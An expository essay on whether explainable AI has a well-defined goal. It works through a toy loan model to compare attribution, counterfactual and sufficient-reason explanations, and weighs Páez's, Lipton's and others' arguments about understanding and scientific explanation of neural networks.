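# Whether explainable AI has a well-defined goal and a unifying theory

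## What explainable AI tries to explain, and the terms of the dispute

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. It deals mostly with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a body of data. Nobody writes down the rules by which the resulting program, called a trained model, rejects a loan application or labels a mole as cancerous. Researchers have built many techniques for recovering something like those rules, or at least for showing users what mattered in a given case, but they have not agreed on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers and computer scientists therefore dispute whether the field has a well-defined goal, meaning a stated outcome and a way to test whether anyone has reached it.

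van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, were already using the name for part of a US Army training game, in which a player reviewing a mission could click on a simulated soldier and ask about the platoon's behaviour. By the publication counts of Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, interest spread through the research community only from 2017, the year in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a four-year programme under that name. Data protection law in the European Union pushed the same way, though its demands were unclear: Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, held that it contained no legally binding right to an explanation, whereas under the ruling in the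 Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) a customer whom a phone company turned away after an automated credit check is entitled to one.

### Why a trained model is opaque

A lender's model may be obscure because the lender refuses to let anyone see it, or because the public can't understand it even after the lender publishes every number in it. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, counts both kinds of model as black boxes, but explainable AI (XAI) is mainly about the second kind.

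Deep neural networks are the standard case. They pass numbers through many layers of simple units, and each unit combines inputs from the previous layer. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists can know every parameter of a network and still not understand how it works, because so many units interact that their activity is hard to match to features a person would recognise in the data. They also cite the philosopher Paul Humphreys's criterion that a computation is opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

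By that criterion, opacity depends on a model's size rather than its type. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observes that a deep enough decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), or a linear model with enough features, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. A model that its developers can follow may be incomprehensible to the doctor who has to act on its output.

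### One output or the whole model

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. In XAI the explanandum may be a single output, such as a lender's model refusing one applicant, or the model itself, such as how it sorts applicants in general. The applicant usually cares about the single output, but a regulator who suspects the lender of discrimination needs to know about the model, since one refusal would rarely show whether the lender discriminates.

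"The model itself" is ambiguous too. It can mean the model's outputs over all possible inputs, or the calculation that produces them. Two programs can make the same decision about every applicant but calculate it quite differently. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) use this fact by reasoning about a logical circuit that makes the same decision as the original classifier on every input. Their results hold for the classifier's decisions but don't describe its inner workings.

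Researchers who want to explain predictions can either build a model simple enough to read, or train whatever predicts best and then apply a post-hoc method, which explains a finished model. A model passes Lipton's strict test for readability, which he calls simulatability, if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which works from a weighted sum of features, and Lipton notes that it cites interpretability as a motive.

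Post-hoc methods mostly study how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, without examining its internals. The main exception is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list readable models among the programme's three strategies. But Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, hold that in practice the programme made post-hoc methods mainstream and treated readable designs as something of an afterthought.

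The vocabulary for all this is unreliable. Lipton found in 2016 that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and ten years later Afroogh and colleagues still find researchers swapping "interpretable" and "explainable" freely. Attempts to tidy up have pulled in different directions:

- Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive characteristic (how far a model makes sense to an observer) and explainability as an active one, covering anything a model does to clarify its own functioning.
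- Afroogh and colleagues reserve "explainable AI" for post-hoc methods that approximate a black box. A completely faithful explanation is then impossible by definition, because it would show that the model was interpretable all along.
- "Transparent" is worse. For Lipton it describes a model whose mechanism people can understand. For Mittelstadt it concerns how people design, test and govern the system, so a network that nobody can follow could still come with excellent transparency.

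Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA chose the word "explainable" to signal its interest in effective explanations and in the psychology of the people who receive them.

Beisbart and Räz treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction. Here, too, both words describe a system that people can come to understand by any means. "Readable" describes a model that people can understand by inspecting it, and "transparent" appears only when discussing authors who use that term.

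### Four answers about one refused loan

A small model is enough to show how the main families of post-hoc methods differ. Suppose a lender's model uses two yes-or-no features. A is 1 if the applicant's income is high and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the applicant has no recent default and 0 otherwise. The model approves the applicant (output 1) only if both are 1, so f(A, B) = A × B.

| Income high (A) | No recent default (B) | Output |
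|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0, refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0, refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1, approved |

The applicant has A = 0 and B = 0, and the lender refuses. Anyone can read this whole model and check each explanation against it.

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number for its share in an output. The simplest kind changes one feature at a time. The output starts at f(0, 0) = 0. Raising A alone gives f(1, 0) = 0 and raising B alone gives f(0, 1) = 0, so each feature has an effect of 0.

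**Shapley attribution.** The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. Here the features are the players, and the method divides the difference between the applicant's output and the output for some comparison case, the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define v(S) as the model's output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all others keep their baseline values. With an approved applicant (1, 1) as baseline:

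- v(neither feature) = f(1, 1) = 1
- v(A) = f(0, 1) = 0
- v(B) = f(1, 0) = 0
- v(A and B) = f(0, 0) = 0

The Shapley calculation changes the features from their baseline values to the applicant's one at a time. Whichever of A and B changes first lowers the output from 1 to 0, so it contributes −1 and the other contributes 0. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is −1/2. The two values add up to −1, the full difference between refusal and approval.

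The number each feature gets depends on the baseline. Compared with an applicant who has a high income and a recent default, (1, 0), both features get 0, because the lender refuses both applicants, which leaves no difference to divide. If the baseline is instead an equally weighted average over all four possible applicants, each feature gets −1/8. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several such variants, all called Shapley values, even though the Shapley value is known for being the only one with certain formal properties.

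**Counterfactual explanation.** Wachter and colleagues proposed telling people how the facts would have had to differ for a better result. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that alters the outcome. For the applicant in the table, changing either income or default history alone is not enough, but changing both is. The explanation is therefore that the applicant would have got the loan with a high income and no recent default. Wachter and colleagues add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, because some features are harder to change than others. For example, an applicant can look for a better-paid job but can only wait for a default to age.

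**Sufficient reasons.** Darwiche and Hirth look for the smallest sets of an applicant's characteristics that guarantee the decision, whatever the other characteristics are. The output is 0 whenever A = 0, so the low income is a sufficient reason for refusal. The default is another, because the output is also 0 whenever B = 0. Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary only if it appears in every sufficient reason, and neither does here. Changing one feature at a time gave two zeros because the unchanged feature still guaranteed refusal. They reserve "because" for decisions with exactly one sufficient reason, so they would not say "the lender refused because of the low income".

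All four answers are true, and they differ because they address different questions. The two zeros are the effects of changing each feature alone. The two halves split the difference in outcome between this applicant and an approved one equally across the two features. The counterfactual describes changes that would get the loan approved, and the sufficient reasons identify what was enough for the model to deny it.

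It matters which explanation the applicant receives. Someone who hears only that income had an effect of 0 may well conclude that the lender ignores income, which is false. If the default is a clerical error, the sufficient reasons show that correcting the record will not be enough for approval, while the two values of −1/2 may suggest that it would get the applicant halfway there. The arithmetic doesn't favour any of these questions over the others, so a case for one has to rest on something else, such as what the applicant wants to do next.

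### From having an explanation to understanding

Another large family consists of surrogate models, which are simpler models that approximate the original and that people read in its place. Suppose an analyst sums up the lender's model as "approve if income is high". This surrogate matches the original on three of the four possible applicants, including the refused applicant, but fails on (1, 0), who has a high income and a recent default. If the refused applicant relied on the surrogate, found a better-paid job and applied again, the lender's model would refuse them again. LIME, a widely used post-hoc tool, varies the input and records how the output changes to build an approximation that only has to be accurate near the case in question. A user who doesn't know where the approximation stops being accurate can make the same mistake.

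Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model does. Measured by the share of matching outputs, the surrogate is 75% faithful. This measure is crude, and even a perfect score would not show that the surrogate reaches its outputs in the same way as the model. For example, a lookup table containing the four rows above matches the lender's model everywhere but, unlike the model, does no multiplication.

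Factivity is stricter than faithfulness. It requires both the explanans (the statements that explain) and the explanandum (the statement being explained) to be true. Páez (2020) traces this requirement to Carl Hempel's work on scientific explanation in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Its defenders warn that without it, Ptolemy's astronomy would count as a genuine explanation of how the planets move. Unlike faithfulness, factivity does not come in degrees. "The lender refused you because it looks only at income" is false, however often the surrogate model behind that statement predicts correctly. The four answers about the loan all meet the requirement, but it is much less clear whether explanations of large neural networks can.

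A person may know a true explanation of something without understanding it. Páez, who argues that XAI lacks a well-defined goal as long as it has no account of understanding, gives the example of a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are largely responsible for global warming but has never thought about the mechanism. This person knows why the earth is warming, but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa. Páez holds that the person does not understand why the earth is warming, because understanding involves being able to say how things would have gone under other conditions. Beisbart and Räz describe a similar view among philosophers of science, that understanding requires abilities beyond knowing an explanation, though they note that not everyone accepts it.

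Similarly, in the loan example, an applicant can correctly memorise "−1/2 for income, −1/2 for the default" and still not know what the lender would do if only the income went up. Someone who understands that the model multiplies A by B can work out all four answers and the decision for every other applicant.

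## The argument that the field has no well-defined goal

Páez's argument that explainable AI (XAI) lacks a well-defined goal grows out of this gap between having an explanation and understanding. Páez states it in a few sentences near the start of *The Pragmatic Turn*. As a series of premises, it runs:

1. People explain a model or a decision to make it understandable to its stakeholders, meaning those who build, use or check the system or have to live with its decisions.
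2. Researchers have no account of what it is for someone to understand a model or a decision.
3. Without such an account, their search for explanations has no well-defined goal, theoretical or practical.
4. Their search therefore has no well-defined goal at present.

Páez offers little support for the claim that explanations aim at understanding, which he introduces with the word "intuitively". He supports the claim that an account of understanding is missing by pointing to the literature, where different authors describe the goal of XAI as explainability, transparency, interpretability or trust, and leave all of these underspecified.

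He concludes only that explanatory strategies will lack a goal unless someone first works out what understanding amounts to. He doesn't hold that XAI is aimless by nature or that its methods are useless. He spends most of the paper on an account of understanding, which he presents as a characterisation of the field's theoretical goal and which would solve the problem if it is right. On this account, people grasp an opaque model mainly through simpler surrogate models.

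Páez has several objections to defining "explanation" instead of understanding. One is that researchers already use the word too loosely, applying it to decision trees, to similar past cases and to heatmaps that highlight part of an image. He warns that if anything that helps someone understand a model counts as an explanation, the term no longer has a definite meaning. He also points out that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model will never have a computer scientist's expertise, so an explanation that satisfies the expert may not help them.

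The loose usage is also a problem for his own argument. If "explanation" just means whatever produces understanding, then explanations aim at understanding by definition, and nothing follows about what the people who design heatmaps are trying to achieve.

### A stronger claim about the word

Páez (2024) goes further in *Axe the X in XAI*. He calls the use of "explanation" in AI a "conceptual jumble" and believes that no amount of conceptual analysis will produce a clear definition. He comes to this after rejecting a proposal to borrow a definition from the philosophy of science, which in his view leaves three options:

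- Researchers could agree on a definition or simply stipulate one.
- They could drop factivity, the requirement that explanations be true.
- They could give up the idea that there is one right way to understand what an explanation is in machine learning.

He dismisses a stipulated definition in one sentence, as unworkable and arbitrary. He associates dropping factivity with pragmatic theories of explanation, which focus on the context in which someone asks for an explanation, and complains that people who apply these theories tend to record how others use the word without asking how they should use it. Instead of settling on a single meaning, he proposes that XAI methods all provide understanding. It then hardly matters which of them people call explanations, and he would rename the field "understandable AI". In practice he also drops factivity, since he accepts surrogate models that are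 only "true enough".

Páez seems to dismiss stipulation too quickly. Physicists stipulated that work is force times distance, so a person who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work on it. That clashes with everyday usage, but it did no harm because physicists had a use for the quantity. A stipulated definition of "explanation" would be arbitrary only if nobody could say what it was for. Páez is also more pessimistic about conceptual analysis than his evidence supports, since the failure of a few borrowed theories doesn't show that every other definition would fail. Even if he is right about the word, the field could still have a goal, and Páez himself thinks that goal is understanding.

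### Earlier and later complaints

Lipton had raised a similar problem in 2016. Researchers kept claiming that their models were interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reading the literature, he concluded the latter. He found that the motives for interpretability were "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some researchers wanted users to trust a model, and others wanted hypotheses about causes in the world, reliable performance under new conditions, useful information for human decision-makers, or fair decisions. These goals can conflict. For example, a hospital might win its doctors' trust with a readable model but give its patients worse care because that model predicts less accurately.

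Lipton also found that the motives share a source, in that people ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data fails to capture what they care about. An employer wants a hiring model to be ethical and lawful as well as good at spotting productive workers, but can't easily write ethics into the formula that training optimises. Another of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, likewise trace the need for interpretability to problems that people have formalised incompletely.

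If this diagnosis is correct, some of the vagueness is unavoidable. People ask for explanations in exactly those cases where they could not write the goal down. If they could give the complete formal definition of success that a critic might demand, they would not need an explanation. Researchers can still test for something narrower, such as whether doctors who see an explanation notice the mistake about asthma.

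A year later, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) suggested more bluntly that interpretable machine learning had no clear definition on which a traditional technical discipline could flourish. It had "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". The title is a stock line from talks and papers about why medicine needs interpretable models, and Lipton complained that few people who repeated it had asked doctors what they would accept. He contrasted this with image recognition, where a developer can build a classifier for ripe fruit without knowing much about the fruit business, because the developer and the client both know what the classifier has to do. He also warned that some demands may be impossible to meet. If borrowers want a decision-maker that knows what a loan is, no explanation technique will satisfy them when the model has only learned to match inputs to outputs.

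Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) made the same complaint from the technical side in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. After reviewing a large number of methods, they found no agreement on what an explanation is. Some researchers offered a set of rules, others a decision tree, and others a prototype (a typical case that represents a group of similar ones). They also found that nobody had seriously tried to measure how comprehensible any of these were to people. Páez quotes part of this passage to support his scepticism, but Guidotti and colleagues wanted researchers to develop a common mathematical formalism for explanations, which is close to what Páez thinks nobody will find.

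Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) state flatly in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* that explainability is not a well-defined goal because it has no common definition, metrics or benchmarks for success. They call "explanation" a suitcase word, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which different people pack different meanings. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, and an explanation that suits the developer, the passenger or a court is useless to the other two. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger needs to hear that it was trying to save a life, and the court wants the rules behind the decision so that it can assign responsibility for the damage.

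Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation would not settle whether it is good. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others that people accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues would instead judge an explanation by its role, its audience and what the system can report.

Researchers still make this complaint. According to Afroogh and colleagues, researchers disagree about who XAI is for, what it should achieve and how to measure its success. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see no consensus on what an explanation is, and found that only 11% of 617 recent papers formally define the objective. However, the critics' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their complaints are not independent. Páez cites Lipton and quotes Guidotti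 and colleagues, and others in this debate also start from Lipton.

### Four different theses

Between them, these authors make at least four different claims, which are easy to confuse.

One argument that explainable AI has no well-defined goal is that the word "explanation" is ambiguous. The evidence for this ambiguity is strong. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports definitions that range from the features that influence an output to everything that makes an AI system more understandable.

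Páez's own premise is that nobody has specified the mental state that explanations should produce. Evidence that the word "explanation" is ambiguous supports this premise only indirectly, because researchers could disagree about what to call an explanation and still agree on how to tell whether a person understands a model.

Another complaint is that researchers present methods without stating the problem they solve. The typical paper, as Freiesleben and König (2023) describe it in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, opens by observing that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust or debugging. It then presents some theorems and attractive pictures, and ends with a benchmark, invented for the paper, on which its method wins. It remains unclear what anyone could do with the pictures. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) gives a more specific example.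 When a patient, Alice, gets an unexpected diagnosis from an algorithm, a researcher may want to explain why the model made that prediction, or which biological conditions led to her illness. These tasks need different tools because a model can predict an outcome from something that doesn't cause it, as when it predicts clouds from rain.

The final argument is that nobody has shown that explanations lead to justified trust or to safety. Lipton asks what "trust" means here. If it is just confidence that a model will perform well, demonstrating the model's accuracy should be enough, and interpretability would add nothing. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish trusted systems from trustworthy ones, and worry that explanations may make people trust a system that isn't trustworthy. An explanation can also be a reason for distrust. In one of their examples, a map of the regions of a cancer scan that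 are important to a model highlights the name of the hospital, so an accurate explanation shows that the model is faulty.

Any of these theses could be true while the other three are false. Some imaginary versions of the loan business show how:

- Every lender says whether its report contains Shapley values, a counterfactual or a sufficient reason, and what problem the report addresses. Psychologists have an accepted test of whether applicants understand the model. Trials have shown that the reports lead people to trust sound models and challenge faulty ones. The reports all go by the name "explanation", so the word is still ambiguous.
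- Lenders reserve the word for counterfactuals and state that their purpose is to help applicants get approved next time. Trials have shown that these work and that applicants come to trust the right lenders. But nobody has ever asked what the applicants understand, so the intended mental state is unspecified.
- Everyone uses "explanation" for a true statement of what made a difference to an outcome. There is an accepted test of understanding, and trials have linked good explanations to safer lending. A company then releases a new tool that draws colourful charts, and doesn't say whether they concern the lender's decisions or the borrowers' real chances of repaying. Most other tools are no better, so the methods don't say which problem they solve.
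- The word has one meaning, each method states its problem, and applicants pass the accepted test of understanding. Nobody has checked whether they now trust the right models. Páez gives a reason to doubt it: trust also depends on a person's interests, resources and aversion to risk, so two people who understand a model equally well may make different decisions about relying on it.

The remedies also differ. A glossary might resolve the ambiguity, but showing that explanations make anyone safer would require experiments with users.

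### Does an ambiguous word leave the goal undefined?

The survey by Guidotti and colleagues is good evidence that it need not. They complain about the missing definition, but they also define four problems formally in the same paper. Let b be a black box and D a dataset.

- In model explanation, the task is to find a procedure f that takes b and D and returns a comprehensible predictor c = f(b, D). The predictor must mimic b overall, and it must be possible to derive from it explanations that people can understand.
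- Outcome explanation asks for the same thing for a single case, so c only has to be comprehensible there.
- Inspection asks for a representation, such as a graph, of how b behaves.
- In transparent box design there is no b. The researcher learns a readable model directly from D.

Fidelity, their term for faithfulness, is easy to test because it can be measured as the share of matching outputs. "Comprehensible" has no definition, and the researchers whose work they review mostly approximated it by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Few considered how much the user already knows, and none ran real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation.

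In the refused loan example, the surrogate "approve if income is high" has one condition and is 75% faithful. The full rule, "approve if income is high and there is no recent default", has two conditions and is completely faithful. The full rule is the easy choice here because anyone can follow two conditions. If it had two hundred, the choice would not be easy, and Guidotti and colleagues' definition doesn't settle how much fidelity to give up for a shorter rule. A test of understanding might settle that. So the formal definitions show that an ambiguous word doesn't imply an undefined goal, but they also leave the gap that Páez identifies.

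Ambiguity causes harm when people move between senses of a word. Gilpin and colleagues observe that AI researchers switch between a technical and an everyday sense when they promote their work. A loan applicant makes the same switch on hearing that income had an effect of 0 and concluding that the lender ignores income.

### Can one method have a clear goal when the field has none?

Counterfactual explanations show that work in explainable AI can have a well-defined goal, meaning a stated outcome and a test for it. Moshkovitz and colleagues use them as their example of a well-specified objective. If a model f refuses an applicant x, the task is to find the nearest x′ for which f(x′) = 1. Anyone can check a proposed x′ by entering it into the model and searching for a nearer input that the model also accepts.

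But which case is nearest depends on how distance is measured, and Páez objects that there is no principled way to choose a measure. Suppose the lender also approves anyone who has a guarantor. The refused applicant, who has a low income, a recent default and no guarantor, now has two routes to approval. Finding a guarantor takes one change, while having a higher income and no recent default takes two. If every change counts as 1, finding a guarantor is the nearer route, so it gives the counterfactual explanation. If finding a guarantor counts as 3, because the applicant knows nobody who would agree, the other route is nearer, at a distance of 2.

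The purpose of an explanation can often guide this choice. Freiesleben and König compare a loan applicant who wants to be approved next time with one who wants to contest the refusal. The first applicant's explanation should leave out age, because nobody can become younger. For the second, "you would have got the loan if you were younger" may be the most useful thing to learn, since it suggests discrimination. The method therefore has a clear goal once someone has said what the explanation is for. Páez's objection holds against counterfactuals computed for no particular purpose.

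The field lacks a way to compare methods that have different goals. It would make little sense to ask whether the two values of −1/2 explain the loan refusal better than the counterfactual does, unless someone specifies what the explanation is for. Freiesleben and König complain that researchers make such comparisons anyway, by picking formal properties, optimising their own method for them, and then using the same properties to score methods that other people designed for something else.

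A shared goal would not be enough to fix this, because it could be the wrong one. Afroogh and colleagues point out that DARPA's XAI programme named users' trust as its central objective. So a large part of XAI had a stated goal, and a questionnaire could measure something like it. But developers who persuaded users to trust a faulty model would have succeeded by that measure.

### Must every explanation aim at understanding?

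This premise, which Páez calls intuitive, is the weakest in his argument. He notes in a footnote that Wachter and colleagues are an exception, since they want explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand". Freiesleben and König add a case in which no user's state of mind matters. A researcher who uses an XAI method to estimate some quantity can judge the method by its speed and accuracy, like any other estimator. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) takes the general view that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit.

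Páez could reply that acting on an explanation requires understanding it. The refused applicant has to understand that correcting the default record alone won't help. This is true, but it doesn't make understanding the goal. A patient has to understand the label on a bottle of pills, but the doctor prescribes them to cure the patient. The applicant also needs very little understanding, far less than the grasp of the whole model that Páez has in mind. His later paper treats successful use of a system as the sign that someone understands it, which ties understanding more closely to action. But the more he relies on this, the closer he comes to saying that any explanation that works produces understanding, and the premise may then become true by definition again.

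*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of an explanandum, in a given context and with a given goal. The definition treats the goal separately from understanding and gives it its own symbol, θ, so even a perfect account of understanding would leave the goal unspecified. This is consistent with Páez's view, since he claims only that such an account is necessary for a well-defined goal, but it means that his remedy would be incomplete.

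His premise is much stronger for people who want to understand a model for its own sake. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a scientist who wants to gain knowledge. They write that there is no complete way to state what knowledge is, so the best anyone can do is ask for explanations that people can turn into knowledge. The scientist can't check whether an explanation worked, as an applicant can by applying again, and so needs some account of what understanding the model means.

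## Whether theories of scientific explanation fit neural networks

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) proposes borrowing a definition of "explanation" from the philosophy of science, which Páez rejects in *Axe the X in XAI*. Erasmus and colleagues think that AI researchers who invent their own definitions are duplicating existing work. Philosophers have worked on scientific explanation since the late 1940s, and Erasmus and colleagues argue that four of the best-known philosophical accounts apply to neural networks just as they apply to any other phenomenon. If so, explainable AI already has a definition it can use, and neural networks are already explainable, however large they are.

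They are responding to a puzzle about medical AI. Many people assume that more accurate systems are harder to explain and that doctors need an explanation to judge whether to trust a system. These assumptions would imply that doctors can't judge whether to trust the most accurate systems, which is odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour.

### Four accounts of explanation and one classifier

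The test case is a neural network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to rate breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It takes a mammogram and returns one of four categories, from fatty to dense. The network has 18 layers, and its developers used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. Its ratings matched expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% in the clinic.

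On all four accounts, some process connects the explanans (what does the explaining) to the explanandum (what is explained). The accounts differ on what belongs in the explanans and what the connection is.

According to Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account, explaining something means deducing it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls across a flat table by citing the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. For a neural network that classifies mammograms, we would deduce the reported category by arithmetic from every weight (the number by which a connection multiplies the signal passing along it), the layout of the layers, the numbers that encode the mammogram, and the rule that the system reports the most probable category.

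The refused loan is a smaller example of the same thing. Suppose the lender's model is a tiny network with one hidden unit that computes max(0, A + B − 1), and the lender approves anyone who scores 1. The formula and the approval rule take the place of laws, and the particular facts are A = 0 and B = 0. The score is therefore max(0, −1) = 0, and the lender refuses. Erasmus and colleagues also list the output value among the premises. They could remove this apparent circularity by leaving the value out, because the weights and the input already entail it.

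Hempel's inductive-statistical account replaces the law with a statistical regularity, so the premises make the outcome probable without guaranteeing it. For example, a patient's BRCA1 mutation can explain her breast cancer because the cancer is much more likely with the mutation. When Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to the classifier, they switch from explaining why it put one mammogram in one category to explaining why it is as accurate as it is. Details of the training process serve as the statistical laws, and facts about the training images as the particular facts.

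Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account holds that people explain an event by showing how it fits into a structure of causal processes and interactions. Processes can carry a change, or "mark", from one place to another, and in interactions they meet and change each other. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work through the interaction of two sound waves, one the inverse of the other. In a neural network classifier, the operations of each layer count as processes and the signals between nodes as interactions.

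The new mechanists, a group of philosophers who mostly started from biology, explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that regularly produce it, with no gaps between the set-up and the end state. A textbook account of how cells make proteins, for example, begins when messenger RNA binds to a ribosome and ends when the ribosome releases a finished protein. For the classifier, the entities are nodes and layers, the activity is signalling, the set-up is the image together with the configuration of the network, and the end state is a category. The explanation could also include the electronics, but Erasmus and colleagues would stop at the network unless something about the classification turned out to depend on the circuits.

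### What complexity takes away

An explanation that satisfies one of these accounts still does so when it is made longer. If someone replaced the law about magnets with several laws that jointly entail it, and added facts about friction and the magnet's distance, the ball's movement would still follow deductively. Extra facts in a statistical explanation may raise or lower the probability of the outcome, but the inference is still statistical, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility thesis: adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon never makes the phenomenon less explainable.

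Replacing a true premise with a false one doesn't count as adding complexity. In a standard example from this literature, a magician hexes some salt and it dissolves in water. An argument based on the premise "only hexed salt dissolves" explains nothing, because ordinary salt dissolves too. An argument based on the true law that salt dissolves in water, with the hex included as an extra detail, still explains the result, though less well.

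Complexity does reduce understanding. To understand something, a person must have an explanation and also grasp it, which means seeing roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. Longer explanations are harder to grasp. Being able to explain something is therefore necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. Developers who make a medical system more complex to improve its accuracy may lose understanding, but they don't lose explainability.

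People deal with this by interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. One way is to explain fewer cases. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, |x|, someone who only cares about positive inputs can use the simpler rule f(x) = x, which is exactly right for those inputs. Another way is to use a surrogate g whose outputs stay close to those of the network's function f, measured, for example, by summing the squared differences (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs. LIME does both by using a surrogate to explain a single case.

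The rule "refuse anyone with a low income" is exactly true of the lender's model but covers only some applicants, while the surrogate "approve if income is high" covers everyone but is sometimes wrong. This causes trouble for the account because a deductive explanation needs true premises, so the surrogate can't be part of one if it is taken as a description of the lender's model. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the surrogate explains its own outputs and only resembles the original. But the applicant wanted to know why the lender refused, and that decision came from the lender's model.

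The thesis seems correct given the four accounts, but that is because none of them includes an audience. A network of this design has about eleven million weights, and reading them aloud at one per second would take more than four months. Erasmus and colleagues recognize that this kind of explanation would do little to satisfy anyone. They reject an even more permissive view, on which the explanation of a network is the physical network itself, because it would make networks explainable but lose relevance to what people want from XAI. Much the same objection applies to explaining a network by reciting its weights.

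The reply by Erasmus and colleagues also leaves XAI without a test of success. On their account, XAI methods produce interpretations, and an interpretation succeeds if the new explanation is more understandable than the old one. Applying this criterion requires an account of what makes an explanation understandable to a given person. Erasmus and colleagues write that a full account of understanding, which Páez says is missing, is well beyond their scope.

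### Are a network's weights a law?

Páez argues that the claim that neural networks are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. If "explanation" means whatever states and causes produced a prediction, known or unknown, the claim is trivial, because every prediction has such states and causes. The claim is false if an explanation must be an explanatory text, a true description that somebody could write down. Erasmus and colleagues say they mean explanatory texts, so the dispute is about whether such texts are possible.

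One objection concerns laws. Hempel required a law to be general, so a statement that only abbreviates a finite list of particular facts doesn't qualify. Páez holds that a trained network is such a list, a set of statements about particular weights that developers fitted to one dataset for one job. This seems right. The loan model can receive only four inputs, so its formula summarises four cases. Saying that any network with these weights gives these outputs would make the premise general, but that is a truth of arithmetic and doesn't depend on any facts about lending.

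The example lacks a law of nature, which Hempel required because he had the natural sciences in mind, but it is unclear how much this matters. The refusal still follows from the formula and the two facts about the applicant, and anyone who follows the deduction can see why the score had to be 0. Páez himself notes in a footnote that philosophers now regard Hempel's two models as museum pieces. A network that doesn't fit them may still have an explanation of some other kind.

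The objection to the statistical version is harder to answer. The classifier's record gives a patient reason to expect the right category, but it doesn't explain why her own scan was classified as it was. Páez compares this kind of explanation to saying that a reliable cat detector will probably detect a cat. Erasmus and colleagues also don't say how details about training could become statistical laws. At best, they have sketched an explanation of accuracy, which a hospital might want when choosing a system but which doesn't help explain an individual diagnosis.

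As for the two causal accounts, Páez considers talk of causes inside a network to be an analogy, because the signals between nodes are numbers and nothing physical travels when one number multiplies another. Physical processes take place in the computer's chips, but he sees no way to match them to the steps of the calculation. He also cites the philosopher Juan Durán's argument that each run of a program uses different physical parts of the machine.

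Durán's argument would rule out far too many explanations. Biologists explain protein synthesis by its mechanism, even though a cell uses different molecules each time it makes a protein. The matching problem also looks exaggerated, because a programmer can overwrite one stored weight and work out in advance how the output will change. Although a weight is a number, the copy of it in a computer's memory is a physical state, and changing that state affects what the computer does next.

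### Can anyone check the true parameters?

Páez's remaining argument would be decisive if it were sound. He writes that nobody can directly access a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, so nobody can verify which weights produced a prediction. Any explanatory text would then be impossible to check. He bases this on the identifiability problem, quoting a standard textbook. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set could rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks are usually not identifiable because, for example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every output the same.

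For example, the lender's network could have the single hidden unit described above, or it could have two hidden units, u = max(0, A) and v = max(0, A − B), and output u − v.

| A | B | max(0, A + B − 1) | u | v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
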